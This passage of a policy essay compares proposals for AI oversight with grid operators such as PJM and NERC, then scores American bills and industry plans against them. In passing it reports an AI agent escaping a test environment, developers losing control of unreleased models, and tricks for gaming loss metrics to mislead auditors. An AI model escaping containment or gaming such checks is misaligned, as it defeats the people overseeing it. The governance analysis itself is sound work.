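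Developers could also change their training to make a model's loss worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text would give the model infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

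Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Companies' figures are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800, but one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. The first reports an average loss per token of 0.8 and the second 1.0. Each company also uses its own test data, so only the shapes of the published curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A coordinator could fix much of this. It could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and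 Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for every company. The third party would have to keep the test text secret so that nobody trained on it.

More fundamentally, frequency reflects the balance between supply and demand, while perplexity measures only the model's capability, much as a demand forecast covers only demand. A closer equivalent would compare what a model can do with how well people can monitor and control it. Pachocki's plan covers both by tying each limit to progress in monitoring, but so far only capability has a numerical measure, which is perplexity.

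Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The second comes closest to measuring the balance. For overall capability, a coordinator could start with the research organisation Epoch AI's index, which puts different companies' models on one scale. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

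Grid operators don't rely on a single number. Spain's grid collapsed in 2025 because of high voltage, which operators have to measure separately at every substation. A coordinator could use perplexity as one of several measures, and a sudden drop in loss would be a good reason to examine a company more closely. It shouldn't treat a steady loss as proof that nothing has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though its models improved greatly.

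### Giving orders

After an AI agent escaped from a test environment in September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. Constantin reports that OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Its rivals could keep working, so only OpenAI was put at a disadvantage. Grid operators solve a similar problem by applying the N-1 rule to everyone and ordering changes when a line carries too much power.

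An AI coordinator could give orders through the compute firms. Heim and colleagues rate closing a customer's account as highly feasible, and compute firms already do it. Shutting down a single model is harder because the compute firm would have to look inside the customer's software to find it. A coordinator could divide the work as PJM does in load shedding, where PJM sets the amount and the local utility chooses the circuits. The coordinator would name the model and give the model firm an hour to withdraw it. If the model firm refused, the compute firm would close its whole account.

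A training run lasts weeks or months, so a coordinator would usually have time to review the evidence before stopping one. But an AI agent attacking other computers might do its damage in minutes, so firms would have to install automatic limits beforehand, like the protective relays on the grid. Closing accounts won't stop a model once someone has copied its weights, the numbers that make it work, onto a computer the coordinator doesn't know about.

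### Investigations and forecasts

Investigation would probably be the easiest of the five functions to transfer to AI. A coordinator could require firms to keep synchronised logs of what ran where and who had access, so that investigators wouldn't face mismatched clocks as they did after the 2003 blackout. Compute firms already hold some of these records, and Heim and colleagues saw them as a way to trace responsibility after an accident. Firms would also need a duty to report incidents, because a company may be the only one to know that its model broke out of a test, whereas everyone notices a blackout.

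Planning would be harder, because developers have struggled to predict which abilities will appear at a given loss, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. They can forecast the loss itself fairly well. A coordinator would also know roughly how much computing each model firm was going to have, since large clusters take years to build and need a grid connection. A utility would face a similar problem if it could forecast next summer's temperature but not how many people would turn on their air conditioning.

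An AI coordinator could delay the next training run until safeguards were ready, whereas PJM can't tell a region to postpone its demand until someone builds more power plants. Larsen and colleagues warn that such delays create an "overhang", because researchers keep finding better methods while the limit prevents their use. If better algorithms doubled the effect of each chip every year, the same cluster could do four times as much effective training at the end of a two-year limit as at the start. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, since the extra time could justify the jump afterwards. They would prefer to restrict research on better pretraining methods too, though a coordinator would find that research much harder to police than a data centre.

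### One model on three firms' computers

Suppose a model firm trains a model on clusters belonging to compute firms A and B, using 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations on each, as in the earlier example. It then rents computers from firm C to serve customers and leaves backup copies of the model with A and B. A bank that uses the model discovers that the model can break into the control systems of power stations without human help.

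With no coordinator, the bank would probably tell the model firm. If the model firm agreed that the model was dangerous, it could withdraw it. If it didn't, the bank could go to C, which could close the account under its terms of service. But C would have only the bank's word that there was a danger, and by closing the account it would lose a large customer and might face a lawsuit. A and B would have no reason to know that anything was wrong. Even if C shut the model down, the model firm could restore it from a backup on computers rented elsewhere.

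A standards body would improve preparation. Its rules could have required the model firm to test for this ability before release, report it within a day and rehearse a shutdown. They could also have made A and B keep matching records, so that investigators could establish that the two runs had produced one model. A model firm that followed the rules might have caught the problem before the bank did. But if it disputed the bank's finding, the standards body could only open a case and perhaps fine it months later, and nobody could order C to act that evening. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 offers less. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it includes internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes part of the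 deal as telling companies to police themselves.

An operator with authority over compute firms would have staff on duty when the bank called. It would already have added up the records from A and B, so it would know how large the model was and where the copies were. It could order the model firm to withdraw the model within an hour, tell C to close the account if the firm didn't comply, and stop A and B from releasing the backups. It could also ask other model firms to check their models for the same ability, a request C could not easily make.

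The order could still do a lot of harm. If C had to close the account, it would take down everything else the model firm ran there, perhaps including services that hospitals depended on. The bank might also be wrong, so an AI coordinator would probably need an equivalent of the grid's make-whole payments for orders that turned out to be unnecessary.

If one integrated company had trained and hosted the model, its managers could have stopped it everywhere as quickly as the operator could. But they could also have decided not to, and no separate compute firm or coordinator would have been able to notice.

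### Antitrust law

Competing companies can't freely agree to slow down. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that US antitrust law generally bans outright any agreement between rivals to limit output, though it permits some collaboration. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that a coordinated pause in development could count as such an agreement. A company that pauses on its own, even under public pressure, faces little antitrust risk because it hasn't made an agreement with a competitor.

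In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration implied in response that the companies wanted to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also questioned their sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose other ways to structure safety talks.

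Similarly, if compute firms A, B and C agreed among themselves to stop serving the model firm, it could sue them for organising a boycott.

Electricity companies reduce this risk by acting through a regulator, since courts generally don't award antitrust damages over rates that a company has filed with FERC. An AI coordinator created by statute could likewise issue orders that weren't agreements between rivals, and Congress could limit any antitrust exemption to those orders. Ferguson's suspicion would still apply to how the coordinator wrote its standards. If established firms had most of the votes, as they do in some of PJM's sectors, they could adopt safety rules that a smaller competitor couldn't afford to follow.

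### Trade secrets

AI companies would have to trust their coordinator with more valuable secrets than the cost figures that generators give PJM. A plant's fuel cost figures are soon outdated, but a better training method could help a rival for years and may take only a few sentences to explain.

A recent inspection shows how this might work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

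METR had still seen the redacted evidence. A coordinator could likewise act on confidential data, as PJM's dispatchers do every five minutes. Outsiders would find it harder to judge whether it had acted well, particularly since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, and giving full reports to company boards and sometimes to regulators. The coordinator would also have to stop its staff from taking what they learned at one firm to a competitor, perhaps by requiring them to wait before working for one.

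### Foreign compute and the coordinator's own power

A grid operator has to deal with its neighbours, but a power failure can spread only to countries connected by power lines. A model firm could train abroad and serve American customers over the internet, and a model built entirely overseas could attack American computers. Heim and colleagues consider adoption by several countries essential, because otherwise developers could move to wherever oversight was weakest. A national coordinator could require domestic compute firms to apply the same rules in their foreign data centres, but this would give it no control over a foreign firm that used its own chips.

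Even within one country, the coordinator would hold unusual power. PJM can cut off a neighbourhood for a few hours, but an AI coordinator could stop a company's entire business and would know its rivals' secrets. A government might press the coordinator to favour a friendly company or to punish one that had refused a military contract. The states' campaign to influence PJM's board began over electricity bills, and politicians would have much stronger reasons to want to control AI.

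Some of the limits placed on grid operators would also help with an AI coordinator. Its staff could be barred from holding shares in the companies they oversee, and a separate body could investigate its mistakes. The law could restrict shutdown orders to defined emergencies and make them expire after a few days unless a court or regulator renewed them. The coordinator would also need very strong security, because anyone who broke into its systems could send a false order to shut down every large model in the country. Heim and colleagues judged that compute firms' defences could stop opportunistic attackers but not skilled and persistent ones.

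## How close do existing AI proposals come to such a body?

None of the main American proposals would create an AI version of PJM, with staff on duty who can see activity across many companies and give them orders. Most would copy NERC or its counterpart in finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which are self-regulatory organisations that write and enforce rules. Three bills in Congress would give the government part of an operator's job by letting officials block a dangerous model.

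### From NERC to FINRA

Christopher Covino made an early case for the NERC model in an article for CEPA, a policy institute, when the Biden administration was relying on voluntary pledges. He objected that a May 2024 Senate roadmap dealt with the banks and hospitals that use AI but left out its developers, which he compared to regulating drivers but not carmakers. He thought Congress was unlikely to give a new agency power over developers. But Republicans had sponsored a bill to have a non-government body set cybersecurity standards for water utilities, and the water industry had supported it. AI companies already had an association, the Frontier Model Forum, that could grow into a similar body.

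Covino admitted that the grid's self-regulation "evolved over decades". NERC could build on nearly forty years of voluntary protocols, but an AI body would have to write most of its rules while learning to enforce them.

Most later proposals use FINRA as their model. It regulates more than 3,000 brokerage firms, all of which must join, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. In April, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed an AI equivalent, mainly because caution puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had just dropped a safety guarantee for its new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If every developer had to follow the same rule, none would lose customers by following it.

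FINRA can also change its rules much faster than NERC. A full revision often takes a few months, while a NERC standard can take years. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas would use this quicker route to keep safety tests up to date. In his example, a model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk, so the developer must run further tests before release. If the developer releases the model without running them, the AI body can suspend it and impose a fine. This would work well for dangers that someone has already written a test for.

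In June 2026, Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO) in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* and listed NERC first among its precedents. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google suggested defining such a model by 10²⁶ training operations at first, and later by a test of what the model can do. Independent directors and industry representatives would make up the board, and a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would supervise the organization.

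At first the FARO would learn fairly little about its members. Audit firms would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework. The auditors would review a predefined set of documents, let the developer correct problems before the report was final, and send the report to the FARO in confidence. Google wants these limits in order to protect intellectual property and sensitive security findings. But documents can be a poor guide to performance. In Texas in 2021, many power plants froze at temperatures their owners had said they could withstand. Google expects deeper audits of the models themselves once the FARO has adopted technical standards.

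Although Google is also a compute firm, its plan for frontier models would give it duties only as a developer.

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. He told Axios he wanted it operating before the end of the year, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA that would report to the SEC.

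### Thomas's design

Thomas thought these proposals left out most of the details that would decide whether such a body worked, so in July he supplied his own. The body's members would be developers with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The government supervisor, rather than the members, would control that threshold, because established companies would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves.

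The money would come from a levy on compute firms, which would pass the cost on to their customers, much like the charges on electricity use that fund NERC. If customers spend $200 billion a year on computing, a 0.2 percent levy would raise $400 million. Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each, so half the money would pay for 200 of them. A developer that bought 15 percent of the computing would provide 15 percent of the budget, compared with 25 percent if four developers split the cost equally. No developer could cut off the body's funding by leaving, as western utilities did to Peak Reliability.

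Thomas treats the levy only as a source of money. But whoever collected it would need to know how much computing each firm sold, and a coordinator could use the same figures to look for large, undeclared training runs.

Thomas gives compute firms one safety duty, which is that they could not host a foreign company's model unless the self-regulatory body had certified it. Openly published models, which anyone can download, would have to be listed on a government registry, and whoever deployed one would have to attest that they hadn't weakened its safeguards. Thomas accepts that a determined individual could still reach a foreign model, but he expects the rules to work better for businesses, which account for most use.

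Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who would form a standing committee with direct access to the board. Thomas takes this from NERC's Reliability and Security Technical Committee, through which industry experts warn the board about new risks. The officers might also need a licence from the body, which they could take to another employer. A committee like this could spread warnings between rivals that rarely share them. It could also get its priorities wrong, as a NERC committee did when it ranked extreme weather a low priority after the 2011 freeze.

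To work out what powers the supervisor should have, Thomas compares FERC with the SEC. FERC can order NERC to produce a standard but can't write one itself, while the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas would combine the two approaches by letting the supervisor request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the industry's response was inadequate. To stop a politically motivated supervisor from taking over the drafting, he would limit the subjects its rules could cover, require it to give reasons and let companies challenge it in court.

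The grid's history suggests the extra power would help in some cases. When companies kept voting down the inverter standard, a supervisor with the SEC's powers could have ended the delay on its own. Those powers would have made less difference to winter preparation, where FERC at first only made recommendations.

Thomas would have independent governors outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. Members would elect the industry governors, and only the board could remove a governor. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. With five industry governors and eight independents, the industry governors could never win a vote alone. But three of the five could block any candidate for an independent seat, so over time they could keep out the people they found most troublesome.

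The body's staff would examine developers at every stage, from choosing data to monitoring a released model, and would test models that companies used only internally. If a developer disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to settle. Appeals would go to the board, then the supervisor, then a federal court. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervisor handled large fines and suspensions.

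This process suits a developer that has skipped a test. It would be less suited to the earlier bank example, where the developer denies that its released model is dangerous. The supervisor could suspend the model, but Thomas doesn't explain how quickly. The supervisor might also not know that firms A and B held backup copies, because Thomas's proposal would not require compute firms to report which models they host.

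### The order that stalled and the accord that followed

Before Thomas published his design, the government had already stopped a model without the help of such a body. After Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas calls this approach improvised and thinks neither side was satisfied with it. Still, the Fable 5 case shows that a government can take a model out of service when the developer is under its jurisdiction.

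The administration also drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with the most advanced models. The draft circulated internally, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Thomas wanted compulsory membership and binding rules, which he thinks would take an act of Congress rather than an executive order. In the meantime, he suggested, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement with protection from antitrust law. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that followed the agreed standards.

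On 29 September, the White House announced a looser arrangement. AI executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, and President Trump called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He said the companies would be "policing each other", but neither he nor the companies explained that day how anyone would enforce the accord.

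Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not manage to introduce a joint bill before the November election. NERC also began as a voluntary substitute for a law that Congress had failed to pass. But its members had separate territories, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers, so a developer that delays a model to satisfy an auditor may lose business to one that doesn't.

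The White House's SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Auditors could tell the government much more than it learns from company announcements. How much more depends on whether they can inspect models and question staff or, as in the first stage of Google's plan, only read documents.

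### SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER

Three bills would go further than the accord. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after its contents appeared in a 269-page discussion draft (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). The introduced version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later "substantial modification" (Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its original training and 3 × 10²⁵ in a major upgrade would therefore be covered. The bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing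 or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Like FRONTIER, the MONITOR Act would leave testing to independent verification organisations.

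Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. The bill is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Developers would be liable for some of the unintended harm their models caused to third parties.

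SAFE is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is already part of the Commerce Department, could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Such limits resemble the perplexity-based ones OpenAI proposed, except that a government office could enforce them.

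Inputs presumably include computing power, so CAISI could cap the size of a training run. Enforcing the cap would be harder. The powers Hashim and colleagues describe all apply to developers, so a developer that split a training run between two compute firms might declare only half of it. An evaluator inside the company might notice, but the government would also need to know where the chips were to check compute firms' records. In the first week of December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of its chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

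Two narrower bills would give one agency the power to issue orders and another the information needed to use it. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Rep. Whitesides's office describes as a response to a statement signed by more than 1,300 AI company employees, would have CAISI track how much AI research AI systems do on their own. In August 2003, MISO's weak authority mattered less than its failure to see the danger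 in Ohio, which is a reason to give a single body both the information and the power to act on it.

SAFE would combine them, but they would start on different dates. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. That is slightly faster than in electricity, where 22 months passed between the 2005 law and the first binding standards. Hashim and colleagues still call the delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. Until the evaluators start work, the Secretary might have little independent evidence about which models to halt. If SAFE hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

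### The case against self-regulation

Many advocates of AI regulation don't want companies to write the rules at all. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged senators to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. They argued that developers had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

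Thomas replies that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and his design would move this influence into a public process with an independent majority and a supervisor able to overrule it. He also thinks about a dozen members would be easier to watch than FINRA's 3,000, though he concedes each would be far more powerful. NERC's experience partly supports him, since FERC and NERC's board eventually overcame the industry's votes against important standards.

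A second worry is that established developers would write rules that keep out new ones. Thomas answers that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so the cost of compliance would hardly matter. This answer is convincing for the largest models but less convincing near the threshold. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. If testing and audits cost $10 million, they would add 7 percent to a newcomer's costs, compared with 0.5 percent for a company spending $2 billion. As chips get cheaper, the threshold will cover smaller companies unless the supervisor raises it.

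There is also a constitutional objection, because American courts limit how much government power Congress can give a private body. Under this "private nondelegation doctrine", a self-regulatory organisation's rules can't take effect without government approval, and some courts have indicated that the government must also be able to change them. In November 2022, a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a new horse racing regulator, partly because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not change the regulator's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power the following month. The supervisor Thomas proposes would have the same power from the start, along with its own authority to enforce the rules. A close copy of NERC would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because FERC can't change NERC's standards.

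An ordinary agency could avoid the constitutional problem. Thomas grants that Congress could let an agency pay high salaries, collect fees from industry and make rules without the usual delays. He doubts that Congress would, because it has never given a direct regulator all three. SAFE would test his view, since its evaluators would need skills that AI companies pay very well for.

An agency would also be easier for a president to control. Thomas notes that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He relies on the private board for the independence that agencies have lost. But his design would still give the power to suspend a released model mainly to the government supervisor, so the most drastic decisions would remain open to political pressure.

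### Scoring the proposals

The table scores each proposal from 0 to 2 against what PJM and NERC do together on the grid:

- **Membership:** 2 if the law would impose duties on both model firms and compute firms, 1 if only on model firms, 0 if joining is voluntary.
- **Sight:** 2 for a continuous view across companies, 1 for tests, audits or reports.
- **Authority to instruct:** 2 if someone could give emergency orders to both kinds of firm, 1 if only to model firms.
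- **Enforcement:** 2 for binding safety standards backed by penalties or a power to block release, 1 if the standards or the penalties are missing or vague.
- **Independence:** 1 point for a majority of decision-makers without ties to the companies, and 1 if politicians can't dismiss them.

Hassabis and Google share a row because both proposed an industry-funded body under federal supervision. Thomas's proposal scores 2 for membership because of the levy and the hosting rule. None of the AI proposals scores 2 for sight or for authority to instruct, the functions that distinguish a system operator from a standards body.

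| Proposal | Membership | Sight | Authority to instruct | Enforcement | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM and NERC, for comparison | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Covino | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Google and Hassabis | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thomas | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| September accord | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FRONTIER Act | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MONITOR Act | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SAFE AI Act | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
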